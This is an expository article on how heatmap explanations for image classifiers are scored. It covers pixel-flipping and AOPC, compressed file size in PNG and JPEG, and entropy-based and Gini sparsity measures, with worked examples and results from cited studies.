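# Scoring heatmap explanations: file size, rate-distortion and the search for a single quality metric

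## Heatmap explanations and what a quality score has to measure

A heatmap explanation uses colour to show which parts of an image mattered to a neural network's decision about it. The colours represent numbers, one per pixel, and a larger number means that the pixel mattered more to the model's output. Engineers use heatmaps to check whether a model gets its answers for sensible reasons. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe a classifier that won the PASCAL VOC image-recognition competition but recognised horses by a copyright watermark. Many of the horse photographs carried the watermark, so the classifier did well on the test images, and nobody noticed the problem for years.

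The many procedures for making heatmaps can give very different pictures for the same image and model. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, asked what makes a heatmap good, and as far as they knew they were the first to look for an objective measure. They mainly used a test that damages the image step by step and records how far the model's output falls. Their secondary measure was the heatmap's file size when saved as a compressed image. Later researchers borrowed rate-distortion from the theory of lossy compression to measure how much of the image must be kept for the model's output to stay roughly the same. File size can be computed from the heatmap alone, whereas a rate-distortion score requires running the model, but only to compute the distortion.

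### Six ways to make a heatmap

A trained model *f* takes an image *x* and returns a numerical score *f(x)* for some class, such as "dog". An attribution method takes *f* and *x* and produces a heatmap. Six such methods come up repeatedly in the literature on scoring heatmaps.

Gradient sensitivity is the simplest heatmap method. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed the derivative of the class score with respect to every pixel and kept the largest magnitude across the three colour channels. A high value means that a tiny change to the pixel would change the score a lot. Samek and colleagues point out that this identifies changes that would make the picture more or less car-like, while most users want to know what in the picture is evidence for "car".

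Gradients also vanish wherever the model's response has levelled off, even for pixels that contributed a lot to that response. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) addresses this with integrated gradients. The method moves in a straight line from a baseline, typically an all-black image, to the real image and accumulates the gradients along the way. It then multiplies each pixel's total by that pixel's difference from the baseline. The resulting values add up to the difference between the model's output on the image and its output on the baseline.

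Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) also uses gradients, but traces them back only to the last convolutional layer, where the network holds a stack of small, coarse feature maps. It weights each map by its average gradient, adds the weighted maps together and sets negative values to zero. For the older networks VGG and AlexNet, this gives a grid of only 14 × 14 cells. Software then stretches the grid to the size of the photograph, so Grad-CAM heatmaps look like soft blobs.

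Two further methods send a signal backwards through the network using their own rules. Deconvolution runs the network's filters in reverse and drops negative signals at each layer. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used it to probe trained networks in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) presented layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP starts with the output score and distributes it layer by layer, giving each neuron a share proportional to its contribution. The total stays constant from layer to layer, so in the exact version the pixel values sum to *f(x)*, and a negative value counts as evidence against the class.

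Occlusion needs no access to the network's internals. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the class probability at each position. In one picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made the probability of "pomeranian" drop sharply, and the network's top answer became "tennis ball".

The differences are easy to see. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) ran three of the methods on the same photographs. Occlusion, with patches 32 pixels wide, highlighted rough regions. Integrated gradients produced a fine grain of positive and negative pixels across the whole frame, and LRP kept fine structure with fewer negative values.

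### Why nobody has the right answer

In general, we can't rank these heatmaps by comparing each with the correct one, because we don't have a correct one. Samek and colleagues note in their 2020 review that an expert would have to understand how the network decides before drawing it, and that is what the heatmap was supposed to reveal.

One substitute people have tried is to check whether the heatmap's importance falls inside a box that a human has drawn around the object. A version called the pointing game checks only the hottest pixel. This works if the model relies on the object, but an accurate heatmap for the watermark classifier would highlight the watermark and fail the test. Sundararajan and colleagues give a milder case, a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which integrated gradients also highlights the leaf. Such context may well contribute to the prediction, but scoring against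 a box around the butterfly would count it as an error.

Toy tasks do somewhat better. Samek and Müller describe one in which a network has to add or subtract two numbers hidden in a longer sequence of random numbers. If the network answers correctly, it must be using those two numbers, so the explanation should point to them. This provides a correct answer to check explanations against, but only for tasks designed to have one.

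A correct heatmap can look very different from an outline of the object. Samek and colleagues compared three heatmaps of a handwritten "3". The first was random speckle. The second highlighted the whole digit, like a segmentation mask, which marks the pixels that belong to an object. The third highlighted the horizontal bar in the middle and the empty space at the left, where an 8 would have strokes. The second heatmap is the easiest to make sense of by eye, but it doesn't explain the classification, because the highlighted pixels alone are not enough to tell a 3 from an 8 or a 9.

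So blank pixels can count for or against a class. When the same researchers used LRP to explain the class "9" for an image of a 3, the gap at the upper left counted against a 9 and the gap at the lower left counted in favour. Which gaps matter depends on the training data, since a classifier that had never seen a 3 could not have learned that missing strokes on the left are informative. The correct heatmap, if we could obtain it, would therefore change with the model.

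### Faithfulness and legibility

The discussion so far has mixed two properties, faithfulness and legibility. Faithfulness is how accurately a heatmap reflects what the model's output depends on. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines it for explanations generally as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. Legibility, which much of the literature calls "interpretability", is how easily a person can read the heatmap, whether or not it is faithful.

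A heatmap can be legible without being informative about the model, and vice versa. A procedure that drew one bright disc in the centre of every photograph would be legible but carry no information about any model. In a 2020 comparison, Samek and colleagues found that the model's score fell faster at first when they removed the pixels ranked highest by integrated gradients than when they used the rankings from the other two methods, yet they judged the integrated gradients heatmaps overwhelming for a human reader. Legibility also varies with the reader. Samek and Müller suggest that an ordinary user may be content with a coarse region, while a developer looking for a fault wants every pixel, including the negative evidence.

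Scores also differ in whether they use the model. A map-only score, such as file size, takes only the heatmap as input. If the model is swapped for a different one and the heatmap is kept, the heatmap may be badly wrong about what the new model uses, but the score stays the same. A map-only score therefore does not measure faithfulness, although it may correlate with faithfulness across some collection of methods. In the 2015 experiment, for example, file size ranked LRP, deconvolution and gradient sensitivity in the same order as the test on the model did. A score can detect a mismatch between heatmap and model only if it runs the model at some point.

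### Pixel-flipping and the area over the curve

The most common way of running the model is a perturbation test called pixel-flipping. Its first version flipped black-and-white pixels, and Samek and colleagues extended it to regions of colour images. It goes like this:

1. Run the model on the intact image and record the score for the class it predicts.
2. Rank the regions of the image by the heatmap, most important first.
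3. Overwrite the top region with values that carry no information about the image, run the model again and record the new score.
4. Do the same with the next region, leaving the earlier ones overwritten, and carry on for *L* steps.

If the heatmap has found the regions the model depends on, the score should fall early and steeply. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) turns the steepness into one number:

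$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left[ f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right] \right\rangle$$

Here $x^{(0)}$ is the intact image, $x^{(k)}$ is the image with *k* regions removed, and the angle brackets denote an average over the test set. Each term is the drop from the original score. The sum is divided by *L* + 1 because it includes the *k* = 0 term, which is always zero.

The following scores are invented. Two heatmaps, A and B, rank the same four regions of one image in different orders.

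| Regions overwritten | Score, order A | Drop, A | Score, order B | Drop, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The drops for A sum to 2.35, and dividing by five gives an AOPC of 0.47. For B the sum is 1.40 and the AOPC is 0.28. Both end at 0.10 because by then the same four regions have been replaced with the same values. A scores higher only because it ranks the damaging regions first.

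In the 2015 experiment, Samek and colleagues replaced 100 regions per image, each a square of 9 × 9 pixels, with uniformly random values. These regions covered about 15.7% of the image. The team used 5,040 images from each of three collections and repeated the process ten times to even out the randomness. LRP had the highest AOPC on all three collections, followed most closely by deconvolution. On one of them, SUN397, gradient sensitivity did worse than ranking the regions at random. The team attributed this to the classifier having been trained on a different set of photographs, which makes its derivatives unreliable on these. Several members of the team had invented LRP, but they argue that the test does not favour it because the test does not rely on LRP's rule that the total stays constant. That argument seems right, though limited.

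Two configurations took about 36 hours to compute on a 20-core workstation, whereas saving a heatmap and checking its file size takes almost no time. This speed is part of the appeal of map-only scores.

AOPC uses only the *order* of the regions. Squaring every value in an all-positive heatmap would leave the ranking, and therefore the AOPC, unchanged, but it would change the picture a reader sees and quite possibly the file size.

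The main objection to the test, raised by Sundararajan and colleagues, is that a photograph full of random patches is unlike anything in the network's training data, so its score may fall for that reason alone. They report that no empirical test they could think of separated errors caused by the damage to the image from those caused by a badly behaved model or a bad attribution method, so they turned to axioms, which are properties any attribution method ought to have. A similar problem may explain the fast early fall under integrated gradients. In the example that Samek and colleagues examined in 2020, a photograph of a dog had lost most of its score after 10% of the pixels had gone, although it looked almost intact. They interpret this as an adversarial example (an image altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the model's answer changes). If they are right, a steep curve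 overstates how much of the relevant pattern the heatmap had found. Samek and Müller add that the test cannot be the only criterion, because one could design an attribution method to optimise it directly.

The test is still widely used, mostly with other replacement values. *H-Sets* (2026) computes AOPC after filling the gaps with a noisy estimate from the surrounding pixels, which keeps the damaged images closer to natural ones. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the area under a deletion curve, where zeros replace the pixels, from the area under an insertion curve, where pixels return to a blurred copy of the image. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, compares four replacements, one of which removes image patches inside the model's computation and so needs no fill-in value. The choice matters. Faithfulness has several formal versions,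 and Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of three such versions can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

### Entropy, and why regular data compress

File size and rate-distortion both come from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948 with *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. Its central quantity is entropy, the average uncertainty about the next symbol from some source. If the possible symbols have probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the entropy in bits is

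$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one symbol is certain and reaches its maximum, $\log_2 n$, when all $n$ symbols are equally likely. In a heatmap with four grey levels, the entropy is 2 bits per pixel if each level covers a quarter of the pixels, but about 0.24 bits if one level covers 97% and the other three cover 1% each. Shannon showed that a lossless code, which restores the data exactly, cannot use fewer bits per symbol than the entropy on average over a long message.

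Regular data compress well because they have a short description. A thousand black pixels in a row can be stored as "black, a thousand times", whereas the results of a thousand coin flips have to be stored more or less one by one. Regularity can also lie in the arrangement. A chessboard pattern is half black and half white, so an entropy calculated from those proportions alone is 1 bit per pixel, the same as for coin flips. But each pixel follows from its neighbour, so the pattern still has a short description. Shannon captured this with conditional entropy, the uncertainty that remains about one symbol once another is known, which is never larger than the uncertainty without that knowledge. He estimated that ordinary English is about half redundant in this sense. Image formats exploit some of these dependencies between neighbouring pixels, so a heatmap's file size reflects the layout of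 its values as well as their proportions.

Lossy compression makes files smaller than exact recovery would allow. Saving a photograph as a JPEG at a lower quality setting, for example, shrinks the file but makes the picture worse. The rate is the number of bits used per pixel, and the distortion is the average error in the reconstruction, usually the squared difference between original and restored pixel values. Using more bits allows a smaller error, and the rate-distortion function gives the lowest distortion that any scheme can reach at each rate.

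Applying rate-distortion to heatmaps means compressing the input image, with the heatmap determining which parts to keep, whereas a file-size score compresses the heatmap itself. The error is measured in the model's output rather than in the image, so the restored image can look terrible as long as the output stays about the same. For example, one might keep the top 10% of the pixels in a photograph of a dog, fill in the rest with random values many times, and average the change in the "dog" score. The rate is then 10%, and the distortion is the average change.

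This resembles pixel-flipping in reverse, but the two can disagree. For example, a photograph might show two dogs, either of which is enough for the classifier, while the heatmap highlights only one. Keeping only the highlighted dog preserves the classifier's score, so the distortion is low at a small rate. Removing that dog hardly lowers the score because the other is still there, so the same heatmap does poorly under pixel-flipping.

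## Scoring a heatmap by its compressed file size

A file-size score is the number of bytes a heatmap takes up as a compressed image, and a lower score counts as better. The idea is that a good heatmap marks the relevant regions and little else, so it compresses to a small file, while a bad one scatters values across the image. Samek and colleagues, who introduced the score in 2015, believed that heatmaps should be as sparse and free of randomness as possible.

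### From heatmap to byte count

A heatmap is a grid of numbers, so it has to become a picture before an image compressor can do anything with it. The procedure goes like this:

1. Normalise the values. Image files usually store whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the raw values need rescaling to that range.
2. Decide whether to keep the signs or take absolute values.
3. Choose the dimensions of the picture and a colour map, which is the rule that assigns a colour to each number.
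4. Save the picture in a particular format, at a particular quality setting if the format has one.
5. Count the bytes in the file.
6. Repeat for every test image and take the average.

In symbols, the score is

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left|\, C\big(g(h_i)\big) \right|$$

Here $h_i$ is the heatmap for the *i*-th of *N* test images, *g* stands for steps 1 to 3, *C* is the compressor, and the bars give the size in bytes. The model *f* doesn't appear in the formula because this is a map-only score.

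Normalisation alone can change the file size a lot. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) describes min-max scaling as widely used. This scaling maps the smallest value to the bottom of the range and the largest to the top. Suppose that every value in a heatmap lies between 0 and 1, except for one pixel at 100. After min-max scaling to 0–255, the other pixels all fall between 0 and 2.55, which leaves them at most four grey levels. The picture looks black with one bright dot and the file is small, even if the original values were pure noise. The paper also mentions scaling by a root-mean-square value, which is less sensitive to outliers.

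In the 2015 experiment, Samek and colleagues handled signs differently depending on the attribution method. For gradient sensitivity and deconvolution, they combined the three colour channels into one non-negative number per pixel. For LRP they summed the channels, so negative evidence stayed negative. Taking absolute values would have treated all three methods alike, but it also creates a sharp crease wherever a heatmap passes smoothly from positive to negative, and creases take more bytes to store.

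A heatmap's dimensions matter because many methods work on a coarse grid. A 14 × 14 Grad-CAM heatmap makes a much smaller file than the same heatmap stretched to the size of the photograph, though stretching adds no information. A partial remedy is to divide the compressed size by the uncompressed size, as *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (2025) does when it measures the complexity of whole image collections. This over-corrects for stretching, which increases the uncompressed size faster than the compressed size.

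The choice of colour map also generally changes the file size. *See What I Mean?* (2025), a study of how people understand explanations, shows a single LRP heatmap in three colour maps, including BWR, which runs from blue through white to red, and Cividis, which runs from dark blue to yellow. The underlying numbers are identical, but the pixel values differ. JPEG also usually stores colour more coarsely than brightness, so detail that a colour map shows mainly through hue may be lost. Saving in greyscale avoids the problem, but the score is then based on a picture that the reader may never see.

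### How PNG and JPEG shrink an image

PNG compresses an image losslessly in two stages. The software first predicts each pixel from neighbours it has already stored, such as the one to the left or the one above, and keeps only the difference between the prediction and the true value. A general-purpose compressor then replaces repeated strings of differences with short references to earlier occurrences, and gives the most common symbols the shortest codes.

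Suppose a row of six pixels has the values 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20. If each pixel is predicted to match the one to its left, the stored numbers are 10, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, which compress well. With a little noise, the row might instead read 10, 13, 13, 17, 18, 19. The stored numbers become 10, 3, 0, 4, 1, 1, and hardly anything repeats. The two rows would look like the same gentle gradient to a person.

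JPEG is lossy. It cuts the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and uses the discrete cosine transform to rewrite each block as a mixture of 64 fixed wave patterns, ranging from a flat tone to a very fine chequer. It then divides the strength of each pattern by a number from a table and rounds the result to a whole number. For most of the fine patterns the result is zero, and long runs of zeros take up almost no space.

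*The Helmholtz Method* (2018), which applies JPEG-style compression to machine-learning data, reprints JPEG's standard table of divisors for brightness. Its top row is 16, 11, 10, 16, 24, 40, 51, 61, going from coarse patterns to fine ones. A pattern of strength 25 becomes 25/11 ≈ 2.3 in the second column, which rounds to 2, but 25/61 ≈ 0.4 in the last column, which rounds to 0 and removes the pattern. These divisors are for quality 50. Common JPEG software halves them at quality 75 and cuts them to about a fifth at quality 90, which preserves more fine detail.

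The two formats therefore favour different kinds of regularity:

| Heatmap | PNG file | JPEG file |
|---|---|---|
| One uniform tone | Very small | Very small |
| Sharp pattern that repeats exactly | Small | Larger |
| Smooth gradient with faint noise | Large | Small |
| Strong random speckle | Large | Large |

The third row probably matters most in practice. Heatmaps from gradient-based methods often contain faint fluctuations that a viewer would barely notice. PNG stores all of them, while JPEG discards many.

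### The 2015 comparison

Samek and colleagues applied the score to the same three methods and the same three image collections as their perturbation test, and saved the heatmaps both as PNG files and as JPEG files at quality 90. ILSVRC2012 consists mostly of photographs of objects, while SUN397 and MIT Places consist of scenes. The average sizes, in kilobytes, were as follows:

| Format | Collection | Gradient sensitivity | Deconvolution | LRP |
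|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNG | SUN397 | 183 | 166 | 154 |
| PNG | ILSVRC2012 | 177 | 164 | 154 |
| PNG | MIT Places | 183 | 167 | 155 |
| JPEG | SUN397 | 25 | 20 | 14 |
| JPEG | ILSVRC2012 | 22 | 18 | 13 |
| JPEG | MIT Places | 25 | 20 | 14 |

LRP has the smallest files in every row and gradient sensitivity the largest. The LRP file was smaller than those of both other methods for almost every image in the three collections, so a few unusual images don't account for the result. The team also calculated the entropy of the heatmaps with a standard MATLAB function, which depends on how often each grey level occurs but not on where the pixels are. LRP again had the lowest complexity, so at least part of its advantage seems to come from using fewer distinct values rather than from arranging them more neatly.

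The size of that advantage depends heavily on the format. On ILSVRC2012, LRP's PNG files are (177 − 154)/177 ≈ 13% smaller than those for gradient sensitivity, while its JPEG files are (22 − 13)/22 ≈ 41% smaller. Because the published sizes are in whole kilobytes, the true JPEG figure could be anywhere from 37% to 44%, but that is still about three times the PNG figure. The formats probably differ because all three methods produce faint noise, which PNG stores in full, adding a large common component to every file. JPEG removes much of this noise and leaves the coarser differences between the methods. Whatever the reason, the order of the methods is more reliable than the size of the gaps between them.

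The order also matched the perturbation test. This is encouraging but weaker evidence than it seems, because three methods can be ordered in only six ways, so two unrelated measures would agree one time in six. The three collections also aren't independent tests, because all three used the same methods and two shared a classifier.

File size also seems to depend more on the method than on the image. LRP's heatmaps average 154 or 155 KB as PNG files on all three collections, and their JPEG files differ by only a kilobyte. The perturbation test gave clearly better results on ILSVRC2012 than on the two scene collections, which the team attributed to cluttered scenes containing evidence almost everywhere. If so, one might expect LRP's heatmaps to be considerably more complex for scenes, and their files larger.

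Samek and colleagues called file size an auxiliary criterion, and their main conclusion about LRP relies on the perturbation test.

### Integrated gradients breaks the pattern

When several of the same researchers returned to file size in their 2020 review, they compared a different set of methods and the agreement broke down. Samek and colleagues saved the heatmaps as JPEG files at quality 75, the default in the Python library Pillow, for two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The average sizes, this time in bytes, were:

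| Network | Occlusion | LRP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 698.4 | 1,828.3 | 5,795.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 693.6 | 2,928.2 | 5,978.0 |

On VGG-16, integrated gradients produces the largest files, about eight times the size of the occlusion files and three times the size of the LRP files. Yet it also has the fastest initial fall in pixel-flipping. This advantage is limited to the early part of the curve, where the adversarial effect may be at work, and the curve later levels off. Even so, somebody using file size as a quick substitute for pixel-flipping would have rejected the method whose top-ranked pixels had the greatest effect on the model.

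However, LRP's files are 60% larger on ResNet-50 than on VGG-16, and LRP also does worse at pixel-flipping on ResNet-50. The review attributes the pixel-flipping result to VGG-16's standard pooling layers, which suit LRP's backward pass better than the ResNet-50 equivalent. The poorer fit on ResNet-50 might also make the heatmaps more irregular. If so, a jump in file size could be a useful warning that a method works poorly on a new network, but two networks are too few to show that this happens in general.

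Occlusion's files are almost the same size for both networks. The review moved its 32-pixel patches 16 pixels at a time, which gives 13 positions along each side of a 224-pixel image and only 169 values. So the low score is largely due to the choice of grid. Moving the patch 8 pixels at a time would give more values and probably a larger file, with no change to the model.

The team may also have saved the heatmaps at different dimensions. With JPEG's standard code tables, even a flat 8 × 8 block takes 6 bits. A 224 × 224 greyscale picture has 784 blocks, which take 588 bytes, and the tables at the start of the file add roughly another 300. A blank picture therefore takes about 900 bytes, more than the average file size for occlusion. The team most likely saved the occlusion heatmaps at smaller dimensions, perhaps as the bare grid. If the LRP and integrated gradients heatmaps were full-sized,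 part of the gap in file size comes from their having more pixels.

Byte counts from different experiments are not comparable. JPEG files of LRP heatmaps averaged 13 or 14 KB in 2015 and under 3 KB in the review, but the two experiments used different networks, propagation rules and JPEG quality settings.

### Compact, localised and codec-neutral

Treating a small file as a good sign assumes that compact pictures are easy to read, that the relevant evidence is localised, and that the codec (the compression format) doesn't favour one style of heatmap over another.

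The best recent evidence on compactness comes from *SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026), which explains image classifiers with line sketches. For 72 photographs of faces, it compared the visual complexity of these sketches with that of Grad-CAM heatmaps, outline drawings and the photographs themselves. The measures included file size in JPEG XL and local entropy, the average entropy of blocks of 11 × 11 pixels. The heatmaps had the smallest files, but their local entropy was higher than that of the line drawings. Participants generally found the heatmaps unhelpful unless the photograph was visible underneath.

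This result compares heatmaps with drawings, and a soft blob without the face beneath it leaves out most of what a viewer needs. File size could still be a fair guide when every candidate is a heatmap in the same style. The eightfold gap in file size between integrated gradients and occlusion matches an obvious difference in how busy the pictures look. But the result rules out the general claim that whatever compresses best is easiest to understand.

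The assumption that the evidence for a class is localised is more doubtful. Samek and colleagues acknowledged in 2015 that it need not be, because overall image statistics can also distinguish one class from another. A faithful heatmap for a classifier that relies on texture would have to spread its values widely.

*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) gives an example from aerial and satellite imagery, in which a classifier labels an image "forest". The occlusion heatmap marks most of the image as relevant, which is reasonable because forest covers most of it, and the paper describes the heatmap as easy to interpret. But its sparseness score, where higher means more concentrated, is only 0.08, against 0.47 for an LRP heatmap of the same image. The paper didn't measure file size, which might well have favoured the occlusion heatmap, since a large even area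 compresses to very few bytes. Edges and texture add more to file size than area does, so the faithful heatmaps most at risk of a poor score are those with evidence in many small, separate places, such as the windows of a tower block or the birds in a flock.

The ideal neutral measure would be Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the data. No procedure can compute it for arbitrary data, but the size of a losslessly compressed file gives an approximate upper bound. If different compressors approximate the same quantity, they should rank heatmaps in roughly the same order. *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* ranked collections of images by compressed size and found that PNG and several general-purpose compressors largely agreed, with rank correlations of about 0.80 to 0.95 (1 is perfect agreement). However, it ranked whole collections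 rather than single images, and it used only lossless compressors. PNG and JPEG ranked the heatmaps in the same order in the 2015 experiment, but that experiment compared only three methods.

A codec can favour one heatmap over another that is just as easy to read. If a heatmap is made of flat squares 16 pixels wide that line up with JPEG's 8-pixel blocks, every block is a single tone and the file is tiny. If the same pattern moves 4 pixels to the right, edges run through many of the blocks and the file grows. Zhang and colleagues had a related problem with line drawings, whose files are unfairly large in ordinary JPEG because it needs many fine wave patterns to represent a hard edge. They used JPEG XL in two modes instead, a lossless one that predicts pixels from their neighbours and a lossy one based on wave patterns. Reporting a score in one format of each kind is a simple precaution for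 heatmaps too.

### Small files from useless heatmaps

Computing the score doesn't involve the model, so a heatmap can score well without explaining anything. For example, a blank heatmap, with the same value at every pixel, compresses about as well as any image of its size can, so it beats almost every real explanation. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) point out a related ambiguity in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. A map with a single active pixel and a uniform map both compress well, even though the first is as concentrated as possible and the second is as spread out as possible.

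Some real heatmaps are nearly blank. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) shows a Grad-CAM heatmap that is almost uniformly dark and fails to locate the defect. Grad-CAM can produce such heatmaps because it sets negative values to zero, which leaves almost nothing when nearly all the weighted evidence is negative. A heatmap can also have a small file because its grid is coarse. For one of the networks that Jia and colleagues tested on semiconductor wafer maps of 64 × 64 pixels, the final layer used by Grad-CAM has a grid of only 2 × 2 cells, and four numbers make a very small file even if they describe the model badly. A test that runs the model may expose the problem. In a deletion test on the wafer maps, where lower is better, Grad-CAM scored between 0.43 and 0.53 on the three networks where it was used, compared with about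 0.1 for RISE, a method that covers random parts of the image and records how the output changes.

A procedure that draws the same soft disc in the centre of every photograph produces small files of identical size. The disc is harder to dismiss by eye because photographers tend to centre their subjects, so it will often cover the object and look like a sensible explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues describe a similar trivial case, an explanation that names the same concept whatever the input. It would be perfectly consistent and very compact, but unlikely to be correct.

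The blurred heatmap is the most practical concern, because blurring is an ordinary step in preparing a picture for display. Smoothing a noisy integrated gradients heatmap weakens its fine wave patterns, so more of them round to zero and the JPEG file shrinks. The smoothing uses only the heatmap, so it can't add information about the model and may remove some. A researcher could therefore improve a method's score without improving the method. But blurring a few isolated bright dots on a black background replaces flat areas with brightness gradients, which will probably make the file bigger. Smoothing every heatmap before scoring would thus improve the scores of noisy methods and might worsen those of sparse ones.

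A defender of the score can reply to these examples that file size is meant to measure only human interpretability. In the 2020 review, Samek and colleagues treat faithfulness and human interpretability as separate requirements, and use pixel-flipping for the first and file size for the second. They claim only that a heatmap with a small file is more likely to be interpretable by a human. On that reading, the central blob is not a counterexample, because it is legible, and a separate test should detect its lack of faithfulness.

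This answers the objection about the blob well and the one about blurring partly, since moderate smoothing may make a noisy heatmap easier to read. It doesn't answer the objection about the blank heatmap, which gets the best score but contains nothing to read. The 2015 paper also claims slightly more than the review. It says that good heatmaps should compress better because they highlight the *relevant* regions and no more, but a byte count can't establish which regions are relevant. A narrower claim is defensible: among heatmaps that have the same dimensions and colour map, and that a separate test has already found reasonably faithful, a smaller file suggests less clutter.

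### Classification and recent use

Dembinsky and colleagues reach a similar position in *Unifying VXAI*, which reviews 362 publications on the automatic evaluation of explanations and sorts the measures into 41 groups. It places file size under "Explanans Size". The "explanans" is the output of an explanation method, such as a heatmap. The review classes this group as assessing the explanation without access to the model, and as meant to capture parsimony, roughly the brevity of an explanation. The group draws on 51 publications, but *Unifying VXAI* credits file size only to the 2015 paper and the 2020 review by Samek and colleagues. The other publications mostly count things, such as the pixels above a threshold in a heatmap or the rules in a rule-based explanation.

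The review also proposes a rough order of importance. Fidelity, its term for correctness and completeness, comes first, because an explanation without it could be arbitrary. Stability comes next, then parsimony. Small size is therefore a way to choose between explanations that are already technically sound.

File size can be a poor measure of parsimony. Dembinsky and colleagues use a heatmap that highlights the entire image as an example of an explanation that is complete but hardly parsimonious. If the highlighting is uniform, that heatmap has one of the smallest files possible, so it would score as highly parsimonious. Counting highlighted pixels would correctly mark it as large.

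Papers in 2026 have continued to use the score, always alongside other measures. Zhang and colleagues treat JPEG XL size as a proxy for visual complexity and acknowledge that such proxies may not fully capture how simple a picture seems. Colin and colleagues use JPEG compressibility to compare six vision models rather than six attribution methods. Their heatmaps, made with RISE, show where in an image an internal feature of the model responds. Of their measures of human understanding, only the agreement between different people's descriptions of a feature correlated significantly with compressibility, and six models is a very small sample.

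The most direct recent test of compressibility on attribution methods is in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026), which introduces a less noisy variant of integrated gradients. An appendix compares JPEG compressibility with entropy and the Gini index, a measure of how unequally a heatmap distributes its values, for six attribution methods on six networks. Different heatmaps score well on compressibility and on the Gini index, and neither measure distinguishes object pixels from noise.

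## Scoring sparsity and shape without compressing the image

A file-size score depends on the image format as well as on the heatmap, and a heatmap with the same value at every pixel scores close to the best possible. Three scores from around 2020 avoid both problems by using the heatmap's numbers directly. Entropy and the Gini index measure how unevenly the heatmap spreads importance over the pixels. Effective complexity counts the pixels needed to preserve the model's output. Neither entropy nor the Gini index depends on where the important pixels are, and a 2026 score called Minimum Spanning Tree Compactness (MST-C) is meant to take their location into account.

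### Entropy of each pixel's share

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, argue that people cannot process much information at once, so an explanation should use few features. A feature is any single input to the model, which here means a pixel. Their complexity score first converts the heatmap into shares. If $a_i$ is the value at pixel *i* and the heatmap has *d* pixels, the pixel's share of the total importance is

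$$p_i = \frac{|a_i|}{\sum_{j=1}^{d} |a_j|}$$

The shares add up to 1, so they can take the place of probabilities in Shannon's formula:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i \ln p_i$$

The natural logarithm gives a result in nats rather than bits (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A lower score is better. The score runs from 0, when one pixel has all the importance, to ln *d*, when all *d* pixels have equal shares. For a heatmap of 224 × 224 pixels, ln *d* is about 10.8 nats.

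If four pixels have shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the first contributes −0.7 ln 0.7 ≈ 0.25 and each of the others −0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.23, for a total of 0.94 nats. Raising *e* to this power makes the number easier to interpret. Since $e^{0.94}$ ≈ 2.6, the importance is about as concentrated as if 2.6 pixels shared it equally.

Bhatt and colleagues accept that a heatmap may be faithful when it gives every feature an equal share of the attribution, but they still call it complex. They measure faithfulness separately, with a test that runs the model.

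They also give an example in which averaging makes the score worse. One attribution method gives two features the values −1 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 1. Each explanation has an entropy of 0, but their average, −0.5 and 0.5, has an entropy of ln 2, the maximum for two features. So averaging several heatmaps to cancel out noise can produce a more complex heatmap than any of the originals. Because the score uses absolute values, it also treats −0.5 and 0.5 as equal shares, even though they are evidence in opposite directions.

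Several software libraries offer a score called "complexity", but they don't all compute the same thing. PnPXAI's documentation page *Complexity* cites Bhatt and colleagues but describes sorting the heatmap's values into ten bins and taking the entropy of the bin counts, which is closer to the grey-level entropy that Samek and colleagues used in 2015. The difference matters most for a uniform heatmap, whose values all fall into one bin. Its binned entropy is 0, the best possible score, while its entropy of shares is the worst possible.

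Xplique does use shares, but averages the colour channels first. BEExAI divides the entropy by the number of features, *d*, to get a score between 0 and 1. For a 224 × 224 heatmap, every possible score would then fall between 0 and about 0.0002. Dividing by ln *d* would use the whole range. Scores from different libraries are therefore not comparable, even when the papers that report them cite the same definition.

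*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a survey of the properties that researchers want explanations to have, says that defining complexity as entropy is computationally convenient but may not match how people think of complexity.

### The Gini index as sparseness

In *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018) measure how unequally an explanation distributes importance among features. They use the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. They argue that irrelevant or weakly relevant features should have negligible values, so that a short explanation can list only the rest. One of their examples is a loan decision, which customers and regulators want explained in simple terms.

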